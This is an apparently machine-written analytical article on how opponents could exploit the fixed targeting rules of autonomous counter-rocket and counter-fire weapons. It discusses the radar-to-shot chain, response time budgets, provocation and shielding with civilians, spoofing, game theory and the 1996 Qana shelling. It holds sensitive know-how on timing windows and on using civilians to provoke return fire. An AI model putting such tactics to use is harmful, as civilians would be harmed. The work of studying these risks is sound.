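# How opponents exploit the targeting rules of autonomous defensive weapons

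## How a counter-rocket system decides what to fire at

An autonomous defensive weapon detects an attack and fires back by a fixed rule, without waiting for a person to approve the shot. An opponent who can predict when it will fire can exploit the rule without breaking into the weapon's software. Suppose an army protects a base with a weapon that works out where each incoming rocket came from and fires at that spot to destroy the launcher. An opponent parks a launcher in the yard of an apartment building and fires a rocket at the base. The weapon fires back and kills people who live in the building.

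Every autonomous weapon has a targeting rule, the conditions under which it selects a target and fires. Opponents exploit this rule, whether engineers wrote it by hand or the system learned it from data. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Sari (2026) describes the usual assumption that operators define a target profile in advance and the machine searches its surroundings for matches. So the rule exists before the fight starts, and an opponent can study it or infer it by watching the weapon fire.

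Nobody has publicly documented an opponent doing this to a fully autonomous launcher-destroying weapon. The parts of such a weapon exist, but in separate systems, and people still connect some of them.

### From a radar track to two points on a map

Both kinds of defence against rockets start with a weapon-locating radar, which sweeps a thin band of sky just above the horizon. When an object crosses the band, the radar's computer checks that it is moving like a shell, mortar bomb or rocket, then tracks it for part of its flight. Gravity and air drag largely fix the rest of the path, so the computer can extend the tracked curve forwards to the predicted point of impact and backwards to the point of origin, the launch position. Both points depend on the height of the ground, so the radar corrects them with stored terrain data.

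The owner needs to know where a projectile is heading to intercept it, which means destroying it in flight. The launch point is needed for counter-fire, which means firing back at that point.

Military usage of "counter-fire" is a little wider. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-09.12* (2015), a manual for radar units, defines it as fire intended to destroy, neutralise or suppress enemy indirect-fire weapons, and divides it into proactive and reactive forms. Proactive counter-fire uses earlier intelligence to attack launchers and guns before they fire, while reactive counter-fire responds to a shot. The apartment-building case concerns the reactive form, because the opponent's rocket triggers the response and the opponent chooses the time and place.

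### Interception

The best-known American counter-rocket system is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), a network of radars, warning devices, command software and guns. The Army assembled it from existing equipment after its forces in Iraq asked for protection in 2004. The U.S. Army's 2012 handbook entry *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)/Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC)* lists "intercept" and "respond" separately among the system's seven functions. A gun intercepts the incoming fire, and a link to the Army's wider command systems supports the response by passing on data that other units can act on.

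The gun is a land-based version of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval weapon. According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), the system starts tracking a detected round for engagement only once it determines that the round threatens the defended area. This targeting rule is fairly safe, since something flying into a base like a rocket is very unlikely to be anything else. Israel's Iron Dome applies a similar test. It estimates where a missile will land and may suggest letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value, which saves ammunition, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017).

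In August 2021, as the US withdrawal from Afghanistan was ending, attackers fired five rockets at the airfield the Americans were leaving from. According to Defense Daily, Pentagon officials said C-RAM destroyed one. Three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without hurting anyone.

C-RAM has safeguards against firing at the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft. Scharre (2016) describes two of them in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The system automatically draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. A human operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that the airspace is clear, and presses a button to authorise the engagement, but does not aim the gun. Scharre thinks C-RAM could in theory engage targets safely and lawfully without the operator, but the Army keeps one to catch problems the designers did not foresee.

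The Army's 2022 manual seems to contradict this, since it attributes "autonomous target detection and engagement" to the gun's radar. Most likely, the gun can run the whole sequence alone, but under the Army's arrangement it waits for someone's approval. According to Sari, the naval Phalanx searches, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. In the same U.S. Army manual, a separate command system sends the land-based gun its engagement commands. This is consistent with having a person at the console, although a computer could in principle issue such commands too.

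Other owners, and the United States with other weapons, do let the system fire without waiting for a person's approval. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with comparable defences that have such a mode, in which people watch and can stop the weapon. Of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting in SIPRI's data, 49 could engage targets without a person's direct involvement, and most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Crews generally switched to the autonomous mode only when an attack left too little time for a human to react.

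Weapons have therefore fired automatically for decades, but mostly at things in the air. This matters for the apartment building because C-RAM's "Do Not Engage" sector and operator's check both concern the sky over the base. The C-RAM gun never fires at the launch site, so neither safeguard accounts for the people around the launcher. If an owner connected C-RAM's radars to a weapon that did fire at the launch site, that weapon would have the system's speed but no safeguard suited to its new target.

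### Counter-fire

The chain from a point of origin to a shot has more links, and in US practice people occupy several of them.

The system starts with zones that officers draw on a map and load into the radar beforehand. The most important is the critical friendly zone, which covers something the commander cannot do without. When the radar's computer predicts that a round will land in such a zone, it automatically requests fire on the launch position unless the radar operator overrides it, according to the U.S. Army radar manual. Officers put a call-for-fire zone around a place where they suspect enemy launchers, and a shot from inside it produces a request of lower priority. The manual also describes a zone for areas the commander only wants to watch, where a detection produces an intelligence report, and another that keeps the radar from reporting friendly guns.

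Together, the zones amount to a written targeting rule, but they trigger only a request to fire. The request goes to a fires cell, the staff section that manages artillery, where people validate it by checking whether the detection is credible and whether the target fits the commander's guidance. They also clear the fire, which means making sure that no friendly troops or aircraft are in the way and that nothing else forbids the shot. A fire direction centre then works out how to aim, and the crew of a gun or rocket launcher shoots. *Counterfire at the Corps and Division* (Gonzalez, 2024), written for artillery officers, recommends routing every radar detection to a single headquarters with full authority to decide whether to fire, because each extra layer adds delay.

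Armies can shorten the chain a good deal. The radar manual describes a "quickfire channel", in which the radar sends its detections straight to the fire-control computer of an artillery battery. Even then the manual requires controls to make sure that someone carries out the clearance procedures. (The edition is from 2015 and the Army issued a newer one in 2021, which Gonzalez cites for the same distinction between proactive and reactive counter-fire.)

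This is about as close as published American doctrine comes to the weapon in the opening example. The radar already issues its request automatically. If an owner removed the clearance step and automated the gun, that request would trigger a shot. Neither change would need a new sensor or a scientific advance, which is a reason to take the problem seriously before anyone admits to having built such a weapon.

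### What a point of origin leaves out

The US Army's main counter-fire radar locates the point a weapon fired from almost at once, according to *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a two-part Lieber Institute article on American counter-fire by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and field artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard. But the radar data don't describe the surroundings or show whether the weapon is still there. Without other intelligence, Ezekannagha warns, the firing location may lead to a proposed strike in a restricted area or on a spot the target has already left.

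If the owner of an automatic weapon does not know who is near a launcher, the owner cannot tell how much harm firing at it would do. The fires cell receives a set of coordinates whether the launcher is in an empty field or in the yard of an apartment building. If the owner does not know whether the launcher has left, the owner also cannot tell whether firing would achieve anything. The launcher may well be on a vehicle that can leave within two minutes, but the residents cannot leave that quickly. An opponent can therefore fire from the yard and drive off, so that the return fire harms residents and misses the launcher.

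Other sensors can supply some of the information the radar lacks. The U.S. Army radar manual suggests sending drones to check what the radar has detected and using networked cameras to get live pictures of a launch site. A camera helps only if it can already see the right place or can get there in time, and a person or software still has to interpret the picture.

The target-recognition software that SIPRI surveyed in 2017 could not detect whether civilians surrounded a target. It compared what a sensor picked up with a library of stored signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank, and reported a match or no match. Military software now applies machine learning to video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects, as Sari recounts, so a current system with a camera over the yard might well pick out people standing in it. People indoors are harder to detect, and a weapon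 that works from radar alone has no picture to analyse.

### The time budget

Why not simply look before firing? Owners often do, but looking takes time, and the launcher may use that time to leave. Gonzalez calls reactive counter-fire "a math problem", and the problem is short enough to write down. Let $t_c$ be the time from detection to the order to fire, including every check, $t_f$ the flight time of the owner's own rocket or shell, and $t_s$ the time the launcher stays put after the radar has located it. Counter-fire can hit the launcher only if

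$$t_c + t_f < t_s.$$

The Army sets no fixed standard for these times, but Ezekannagha gives an example in the Lieber Institute article. A rocket takes roughly one minute to reach a target 50 kilometres from the owner's rocket system. Validating the detection, clearing the airspace, getting approval and transmitting the order take another one to two minutes "at best". The target launcher therefore has to stay in place for two or three minutes to be hit, and longer if the network is poor or several levels of command must approve.

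The owner has little control over $t_s$, which depends on the opponent's crew, or over flight time, which depends mostly on distance and the weapon. That leaves $t_c$, which the owner could shorten by automating the checks. If a machine could do them instantly, the two or three minutes would shrink to about one, and the owner could hit launchers that now get away. This may save the lives of soldiers under rocket fire.

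Those one or two minutes are also the only time in which a person could notice that the coordinates fall on an apartment building. Even with $t_c$ at zero, the rocket spends a minute in the air, so the owner can at most know that the launcher was there when the rocket left. Firing sooner makes it more likely that the launcher is still in the yard, but it doesn't help the owner find out who else is there.

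### What Maven, TITAN and ASTARTE add

American planners can use software to speed up the check instead of accepting a slow one or skipping it. The Lieber Institute article examines three systems meant to do this.

The Maven Smart System merges data from many sensors and uses machine learning and hand-written rules to produce a ranked queue of possible targets, each with a partly completed file. It is most useful for proactive counter-fire, where there is time to study patterns. In one series of Army exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the efficiency of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

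TITAN (Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node) is a ground station that combines data from space, aircraft and ground sensors. It is the most relevant system here because it can take the launch point calculated by a radar, add other intelligence about the location, attach an estimate of confidence and pass on a structured recommendation. ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) keeps a live picture of what is flying where, so that a unit can check more quickly that its fire will not hit friendly aircraft.

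As of April 2026, none of the three systems fires a weapon itself (Ezekannagha, *Fighting at Machine Speed*, part 2, Lieber Institute, 2026). They are what Sari calls decision-support systems, which give people assessments and recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force itself. Sari finds automated tools at every stage of targeting, from discovery to execution, but no existing system that automates the whole selection process.

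How much TITAN would help with the launcher in the yard depends on what the system's owner already knows. If a map layer marks the building as residential, or a drone passed over that morning, the recommendation can include that information. Software of this kind gets existing information to the decision-maker sooner, but if nobody has collected any, the faster recommendation is still based on the point of origin. ASTARTE prevents collisions in the air and does not help identify who lives near the launcher.

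### The rule, the objective and the law

An owner who wanted to join these parts into one autonomous weapon would have to decide what it should fire at, and there are broadly two ways to do this. Engineers can write the targeting rule directly, for example "fire at any point of origin from which a round is heading for the base". Or they can give the system an objective function, a quantity to maximise, such as launchers destroyed minus the cost of firing, and let training or calculation produce the rule. Neither example takes civilian deaths into account, though the omission need not be malicious or even careless. A designer can add a term for civilian harm, but the system then needs a way to estimate that harm, and the point of origin does not provide one.

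The law still requires whoever decides on the attack to consider it. The second part of the Lieber Institute article takes the three most important principles from the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual. Distinction means that attackers may direct fire at military objectives but never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce the risk to civilians when planning and carrying out an attack.

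Ezekannagha argues that counter-fire satisfies distinction because an opposing force's artillery is always a military objective under the law. She adds that because a launcher can move, the status of its location may be in doubt by the time the owner fires. On her view, the launcher in the yard is itself a lawful target. Whether the owner may fire at it there depends on how many people the shot is likely to kill, how much the loss of one launcher would matter to the opponent, and what the owner could feasibly check in the minute or two available.

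## Theory: how a predictable rule is turned against its owner

An opponent who wants return fire to kill people in an apartment building needs the weapon to work properly. The opponent fires a real rocket from a real launcher, the radar has to find the launch position, and the shell has to reach it. Other ways of exploiting a targeting rule depend on the weapon holding its fire or making a mistake. A remedy for one kind of exploit often does nothing about another, so it helps to separate them first.

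### Four manoeuvres

Provocation and shielding both involve placing a real target where the owner's fire would harm civilians. In provocation, the opponent wants to draw that fire; in shielding, the opponent wants to prevent it. A launcher in someone's yard could be either, and video from a drone overhead would look the same in both cases. Some opponents may be content with either outcome, because if the weapon fires, the owner gets blamed for the deaths, and if it doesn't, the launcher survives to fire again.

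A decoy is a false target, such as a dummy launcher, that draws fire or uses up ammunition. Whether it works depends on what triggers the weapon. A dummy that launches nothing gives a counter-fire radar nothing to track, but it might fool a drone that uses a camera to search for launchers.

Spoofing means feeding false data to a sensor or classifier (software that sorts sensor data into categories) so that the system misreads the scene. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warns NATO planners that today's image-analysis techniques were not designed with intelligent opponents in mind. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, write that until recently hardly anyone took the deliberate exploitation of such flaws in autonomous weapons seriously.

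Better recognition helps against decoys, and against spoofing that disguises or invents a target, because both rely on the weapon making an error about the target. It doesn't help against provocation, where the weapon correctly identifies a launcher in a residential yard and fires at it as instructed. The fault is in the objective function, which counts the launcher but leaves out the people around it. Better recognition would put those people at more risk, because the weapon would overlook fewer launchers and so fire into the yard more often.

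Two invented scenarios in Colijn and Podar (2025), *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrate the difference. In one, a drone ordered to neutralise enemy targets finds one in a crowded marketplace and attacks without considering the civilians. The drone identifies the target correctly, but its objective is incomplete. In the other, a system must reduce the enemy's presence, which it measures by the sound of gunfire, and it attacks construction sites and fireworks. A sensor that could tell gunfire from fireworks would help a good deal here. Neither scenario includes an opponent who sets a trap, but an opponent could set one by arranging to be in the marketplace or by lighting the fireworks.

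### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the owner's rule determines which manoeuvre benefits the opponent. Suppose the owner values destroying a launcher at 10, hits it with probability 0.6 and loses 1 by firing. On average, firing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the owner.

The opponent gains 3 from each launch, loses 10 if the owner hits the launcher, and gains 1 for each civilian the return fire kills. The gain from deaths stands for whatever the opponent gets out of them, such as recruits or foreign pressure on the owner. If $d$ is the expected number of deaths, a launch that draws return fire is worth

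$$3 - 0.6 \times 10 + d = d - 3$$

to the opponent. A launch that draws no fire is worth 3, and not launching at all is worth 0.

Under Rule A the owner ignores civilians, so firing is worth 5 to the owner everywhere and the weapon always fires. In an open field with nobody nearby, the opponent can expect −3 from launching, so counter-fire deters it as the owner intended. In a yard where the return fire would kill 8 people on average, the opponent can expect +5. The weapon does equally well in both places by the owner's measure, so the owner could not detect the problem by counting destroyed launchers.

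Under Rule B the owner subtracts 1 for each expected death, so firing is worth $5 - d$, which is −3 in the yard. The weapon does not fire, the residents live, and the opponent gets +3 by shielding. Rockets keep landing on the base, and the yard is still a better place to launch from than the field. In return, the rule limits what the opponent can gain by provoking the weapon to fire. It fires only when expected deaths are below 5, which keeps that gain below 2, so an opponent with these preferences would rather shield than provoke.

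The limit applies to each shot separately, so twenty shots with 4 expected deaths each would still kill 80 people on average. The weight of 1 per death is also arbitrary, and the legal rule of proportionality does not supply a better number.

Rule B works only as well as the owner's count of the people near the launcher. If the owner wrongly believes the building is empty, the weapon fires and the opponent gets +5 again. If the owner wrongly believes the empty field is full of people, the weapon holds its fire and the opponent gets +3 instead of −3. With these numbers, the opponent gains 2 by hiding real civilians and 6 by faking them. Under Rule A the opponent would have no reason to do either, because the count has no effect on the weapon.

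If the owner hit the launcher every time, firing would be worth $9 - d$, so the weapon would fire into the yard despite 8 expected deaths. The opponent would get only +1, less than it now gets by shielding. But unless the more accurate weapon also killed fewer bystanders, under Rule B it would be expected to kill eight people whom it now spares.

Now suppose the owner intercepts 90% of the rockets and never fires back, so the launcher survives. One rocket in ten gets through, which makes a launch worth 0.3 to the opponent, whether from the field, the yard or anywhere else. This assumes the opponent's whole gain of 3 comes from rockets that get through, but some of it may come from being seen to launch, which interception doesn't prevent. The calculation also leaves out the price of interceptors.

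Interception helps the residents much less if the owner adds it to Rule A. The opponent still gains 0.3 − 6 + 8 = 2.3 from using the yard. If the owner combines interception with Rule B and counts correctly, the opponent loses more than it gains from every launch that draws fire, and it gains only 0.3 from shielding.

These results change if the launcher is cheap, so that the opponent loses only 1 when the owner hits it. Counter-fire then fails to deter launches even from the open field, where the opponent now gets +2.4.

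| Owner's policy | Opponent's loss if the launcher is hit | Open field | Yard, 4 expected deaths | Yard, 8 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | −3 | +1 | +5 |
| Rule B | 10 | −3 | +1 | +3 |
| Rule A | 1 | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.4 |
| Rule B | 1 | +2.4 | +6.4 | +3 |
| Interception only | 10 or 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

With the cheap launcher, Rule B no longer makes shielding the better choice. Provocation is worth $2.4 + d$, which exceeds the 3 from shielding when the opponent expects more than 0.6 deaths. The opponent gains most at a site where it expects slightly fewer than 5 deaths. Provocation can beat shielding under Rule B whenever the opponent loses less than about 8.3 with the launcher.

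The owner can respond by reassessing the launcher's value. If the opponent can replace it easily, destroying it may be worth 2 rather than 10. Firing is then worth $0.2 - d$, so the weapon hardly ever fires near civilians. Provocation gains the opponent at most 2.6, and the opponent goes back to shielding. An owner who overvalues easily replaced launchers gives the opponent more to gain from provocation.

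### Behavioural hacking

In the example, the opponent knows which rule the owner uses and acts on that knowledge. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour, and lists it separately from breaking into the software and from sending false data.

Scharre illustrates this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market using trading algorithms. Scharre classes the alleged conduct as behavioural hacking, although researchers think the crash had several causes. Regulators responded to the crash with rules that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Scharre points out that nobody in a war has the authority to call a halt for both sides.

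An owner can't solve the problem simply by making the weapon hard to predict. According to Scharre, operators keep an autonomous system under control in two ways, by predicting what it will do and by correcting it when it fails. The owner therefore needs some of the same knowledge that the opponent exploits.

Scharre argues that people are harder to exploit because they can ignore an order that makes no sense, or dismiss target coordinates that turn out to be their own base. This is convincing for the danger that most concerns Scharre, an opponent who turns a weapon on its owner's forces, but less so for provocation, because an order to fire at a launcher that has just attacked the base does make sense. A gun crew with standing orders to fire at every point of origin would be about as predictable as Rule A.

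Speed adds to the difficulty. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) compares combat between automated systems to unarmed fighting. Fighters first size each other up and try to mislead each other. Once the blows start, they rely on trained reflexes because stopping to think would leave them exposed. A fighter trained to strike at any opening will presumably strike at a false one too.

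Feldman and colleagues also warn that developers often settle on a single best model for a given set of data. If an army uses that model everywhere, an opponent who obtains one copy can study the weaknesses of all of them. The researchers recommend fielding several different models and revising them regularly. This makes sense against spoofing, because each model is likely to have somewhat different weaknesses. It would do little against provocation, because ten differently built models would all fire into the yard if their owner set each one to maximise launchers destroyed.

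The opponent gains from predicting the rule only where the rule departs from what the owner wants and the opponent can create that situation. Under Rule A, the opponent can predict the response in the open field as well as in the yard, but loses 3 by launching in the field.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe several ways this can happen without anyone meaning harm, such as when selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. They call the failure adversarial Goodhart when someone with different goals causes it.

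In their simplest model, a regulator has a true goal $G_R$ but can act only on a metric $M_R$, which differs from the goal by some amount $X$. An agent with its own goal $G_A$ sees the regulator's metric and then chooses a metric $M_A$ of its own:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

The agent looks for cases that serve its own goal and have a large $X$. When the regulator then selects for high $M_R$, it picks many of the cases the agent prepared.

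The launcher example fits this quite well. The owner is the regulator, and under Rule A the metric gives every shot a value of 5. Suppose the owner weighs civilian deaths at the rate in Rule B. The true value of a shot is then 5 in the field and −3 in the yard, so $X$ is 0 in the field and 8 in the yard. $X$ is the expected number of deaths, and the opponent picks the launch site with that number in mind. If the owner never fired back, the yard would be no better for the opponent than the field. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that, in general, the agent's metric may be useless as a guide to its own goal until the regulator acts.

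The opponent's choice of launch site matters a great deal. If launch sites were scattered at random, most would have few people nearby and a handful would have many. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a measure depends on the tail of such a distribution, meaning how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. With some distributions, optimising the measure further stops helping the true goal, and with others it does harm. Long tails make trouble more likely. But an opponent with a mobile launcher can drive to a crowded site instead of waiting for one to come up by chance.

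Manheim and Garrabrant intend their equations as an illustration. In their model, the regulator picks a metric and the agent adapts, but the regulator cannot then respond. A real owner could notice the adaptation and switch from Rule A to Rule B, which would leave a smaller $X$ made up of miscounts. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the classification, accepts adversarial Goodhart as a useful category but calls it "extremely broad" compared with the others.

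AI researchers sometimes use the term for a trained system that manipulates the measure used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it in this sense, and warns that its experimental results may not hold for such systems because the models it tested were not capable enough to attempt such manipulation. In the launcher example, the manipulation comes from an outside opponent, who arranges the situation in which the weapon pursues the objective it was given.

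### Subversion

*Subverting Skynet* (Maschmeyer, 2022) defines subversion as exploiting flaws in a complex system to make it behave in unexpected ways, and even to turn it against its makers. Logical rules and routines determine what an autonomous weapon does, and those rules inevitably contain flaws. An opponent can tamper with the algorithm during design, poison its training data, or manipulate the physical objects that the weapon has learned to respond to.

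Manipulating objects covers decoys and some kinds of spoofing. Provocation fits less well, because the launcher is genuine and the weapon works as its engineers specified. The targeting rule has no term for civilian deaths, which could be called a flaw, but a programmer checking the code for errors would not find it.

Maschmeyer's remedies also fit provocation poorly. Maschmeyer finds no technical fix and proposes two strategic ones: the owner can use counterintelligence to detect and pre-empt subversion, or keep enough human forces to defeat weapons that go rogue. Both reduce the weapons' military value, and Maschmeyer concludes that the problems of deploying them currently outweigh the opportunities. Counterintelligence might reveal that an opponent plans to use the yard. But a weapon that fires into the yard has not gone rogue, so forces kept to stop rogue weapons would have no reason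 to intervene.

### Commitment games and randomising

In what game theorists call a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a course of action, and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. An owner who loads a targeting rule into a weapon is in much the same position as the leader.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example of why commitment can help. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects Up and plays Left, and each side gets 1 point. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to choose at random, with Down slightly more likely than Up. Right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader now averages almost 2.5. The follower knows the probabilities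 but moves without knowing which option was drawn.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to a strategy gets at least as much as in the ordinary equilibrium of the game without commitment, which suggests that predictability is not always a weakness. The leader does have to choose the best commitment, which requires knowing how the follower will reply. The best commitment is also defined by the leader's own payoffs, so if these leave out civilian deaths, the theorem does not show that residents benefit. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, study law enforcement and find that commitment is not always in the enforcer's interest.

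Suppose the weapon in the launcher example randomises, firing back with probability $q$. In the open field, where the expensive launcher is at risk, the opponent gets $3 - 6q$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds one half. An owner who can respond to only 51% of launches can therefore deter them nearly as well as one who responds to all. In the yard with 8 expected deaths, the opponent gets $3 + 2q$, which is at least 3 and rises with $q$. Randomising means the opponent can't be sure of a response, but no value of $q$ makes launching from the yard unprofitable. The owner's best choice there is $q = 0$, as Rule B prescribes.

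Even in the field, the calculation depends on what the opponent does when indifferent. At exactly one half, launching and staying at home are equally good for the opponent, and the usual solution assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, study games in which both sides' payoffs are drawn at random. They show that, with probability one, there is a single best commitment, and if it involves randomising it is unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off.

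The owner can move away from the edge, for instance by firing 60% of the time. If the margin is too thin, an opponent who makes small mistakes, or who will accept a small loss, can still do real damage. This problem disappears in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The launcher game under Rule A is not such a game, because the opponent gains from deaths that carry no penalty in the owner's objective function.

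Bulinski and colleagues list systems based on these models that have helped to plan security at Los Angeles airport, assign air marshals to flights and schedule US Coast Guard patrols. In each case, a planner has to decide where to put a limited number of guards, assuming that an attacker gains nothing from being caught. This assumption fails when an opponent uses provocation, because the opponent wants the defender to respond.

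The owner may also not know what the opponent wants. Researchers have proposed algorithms that learn this by committing to different strategies and observing how the opponent responds. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can defeat such algorithms by responding as if it had different goals. For example, an opponent planning a provocation might behave for a while as if it only wanted to keep launchers safe. The defender usually ends up with the strategy that is safest against the worst possible attacker, which it could have worked out without the algorithm. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy for using what it learns, which significantly improved the defender's results in their tests.

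### Provocation as a strategy

Political scientists have studied provocation mostly in conflicts between governments and armed groups, where people decide on the response. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) describes provocation as a group's attempt to goad a government into a military response that harms civilians in the group's home territory. The group hopes these civilians will conclude that the government is evil and that the group's radical aims are justified. Kydd and Walter give the example of the Basque separatist group ETA. For years, the Spanish government responded to ETA's attacks by repressing the wider Basque community, which turned many Basques against the government even if they didn't approve of the attacks.

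Kydd and Walter argue that provocation works only if the government is capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the group claims to represent, while one that respects human rights too much to punish indiscriminately won't give the group the reaction it wants. But restraint also makes it easier for the group to keep attacking and wear the government down, a strategy they call attrition. Rules A and B involve a similar trade-off, because an owner who stops firing into yards faces fewer provocations but more shielded launchers.

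A government may have reasons to respond harshly anyway. A large operation might destroy the group's leadership or discourage other groups. Voters also want to see action, and they can't see the infiltration and intelligence work that would harm fewer civilians. Public pressure can't change how an autonomous weapon responds during a rocket attack, but the officials who approve its targeting rule may feel that pressure beforehand.

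*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) models this idea formally. An extremist faction competes with a moderate one for a population's support, and decides whether to attack the government in the hope of provoking a crackdown. The crackdown can radicalise people by damaging the economy or by changing what they think of the government's motives. If the government could have responded selectively and chose not to, people learn that it cares little about them. Bueno de Mesquita says in a summary from Washington University in St. Louis that when the group operates inside an ethnic or religious enclave, governments find it especially hard to reduce the threat without sending that signal.

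It isn't obvious how this applies to an automatic weapon. A shot that follows from a rule written months earlier reveals little about what the owner thinks when the weapon fires. The decision to field a weapon with Rule A may reveal a good deal, if people know the owner could have chosen Rule B. An owner who wants others to believe it will show restraint could try to make that restraint binding. Lake (2002), in *Rational Extremism*, suggests that a government can commit itself to a moderate military response by acting through a multilateral coalition.

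All these accounts assume that civilians, or some other audience, will blame the side that fired. In the worked example, this assumption appears as the opponent's gain of 1 per death. If each death is instead worth $b$ to an opponent with the expensive launcher, the opponent's net gain from using the yard under Rule A is $8b - 3$, so provocation benefits the opponent only when $b$ is above 0.375. If residents blame the people who parked a launcher under their windows, $b$ could fall to zero or below, and the opponent would then lose at least as much as in the open field. Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson likewise find that provocation can succeed but need not, and researchers have used data from real wars to find out how often it does.

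## Case studies: return fire by human crews at launch sites among civilians

Soldiers have fired back at launch sites among civilians in several wars, and investigators have reconstructed a few of these incidents almost minute by minute. In all of them, officers or crews, rather than an autonomous weapon, decided to fire, sometimes after long checks, and civilians still died.

An opponent that launches from beside civilians may want to draw return fire (provocation) or prevent it (shielding). It may also have no plan for the civilians, and fight there because it lives there or because the ground is good. Investigators have mostly asked about shielding, which the law prohibits by name. The Red Cross definition of shielding, which the retired US Air Force general Dunlap quotes in *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism*, requires a specific intent to prevent an attack by keeping military objectives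 and civilians together. A crew that hoped to draw fire would not meet that definition, so an investigator could rule out shielding without considering provocation.

### Qana, April 1996

On 18 April 1996, Israeli artillery hit a compound of the UN peacekeeping force in Qana, a village in southern Lebanon. More than 800 Lebanese had taken refuge there from Israeli bombardment, and about 100 people died. In *Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali (1996) sent the Security Council a report by his military adviser, Major-General Franklin van Kappen, who had surveyed the site and questioned witnesses and Israeli officers.

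Fighters from the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had fired six to eight rockets that day from two sites 350 and 600 metres south-east of the compound. About 15 minutes before the shelling, they also fired five to eight mortar rounds from a third site, 220 metres from the compound's centre. The mortar had been there since before noon, and the peacekeepers had not removed it. Three days earlier, a Fijian peacekeeper had been shot in the chest while trying to stop Hezbollah from firing rockets. When the Fijians heard the mortar, they immediately began moving civilians into shelters because they expected Israel to fire back.

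Israeli officers told van Kappen that mortar shells had landed as close as 40 metres from one of their patrols. Israeli radar located two launch sites, at 13:52 and 13:58, and automatically sent the data to an artillery battalion and to the regional headquarters, Northern Command, where people took over. The battalion checked the map, saw that one target was 200 to 300 metres from a UN position, and asked for instructions. Northern Command rechecked the data and gave permission. Fairly senior officers were involved in the decision. The guns opened fire at 14:07, 15 minutes after the first detection.

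American doctrine calls this check clearing the fire, and Israel later said that Northern Command had got it wrong. Someone had marked the compound with a pin about 100 metres north of its real position, and whoever measured the distance had treated the compound as a single point. As a result, officers thought the target was about 350 metres from the compound, when it was 180 metres from the compound's edge. The Israelis also said they had not known that large numbers of civilians were inside. Van Kappen did not pursue this, on the grounds that the compound was not a legitimate target whoever was in it.

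The Israelis said the battery had fired 38 shells at the mortar site with all four guns converging on it. The shells should therefore have landed around a single point, but Van Kappen found two clusters of impacts with centres about 140 metres apart, one near the mortar and the other on the middle of the compound. Almost all the air-burst shells had exploded in the area of the compound, although the Israelis said the crew had mixed its fuses at random. Several witnesses noticed the fire shift from the mortar site to the compound. Israeli officers had repeatedly denied having aircraft over Qana, but a peacekeeper's video showed a drone and a helicopter there during the shelling. Van Kappen concluded that gross technical or procedural error was unlikely to be the cause, though he couldn't rule it out.

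Israel's director of artillery, Brigadier-General Dan Harel, then corrected parts of the first account. He said that a drone had been flying over southern Lebanon but had reached Qana only after the shelling. He could not explain the two clusters, but still attributed the deaths to errors and chance. In *U.N. Report Disputes Israel on Shelling*, the Los Angeles Times quoted Israel's chief of staff as saying that only "a disturbed mind" would think the army had meant to hit the compound. Van Kappen replied that the misplaced pin explained why Israel had fired so close to the compound, but not why the shells had landed on it.

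How relevant Qana is to targeting rules depends on whether the shelling of the compound was deliberate. If Israel's account is right, a crew fired at a point of origin and hit the compound because of bad map data and stray shells, which could also happen with an automatic gun. If someone deliberately moved the fire onto the compound, the deaths resulted from a decision that no rule about points of origin required.

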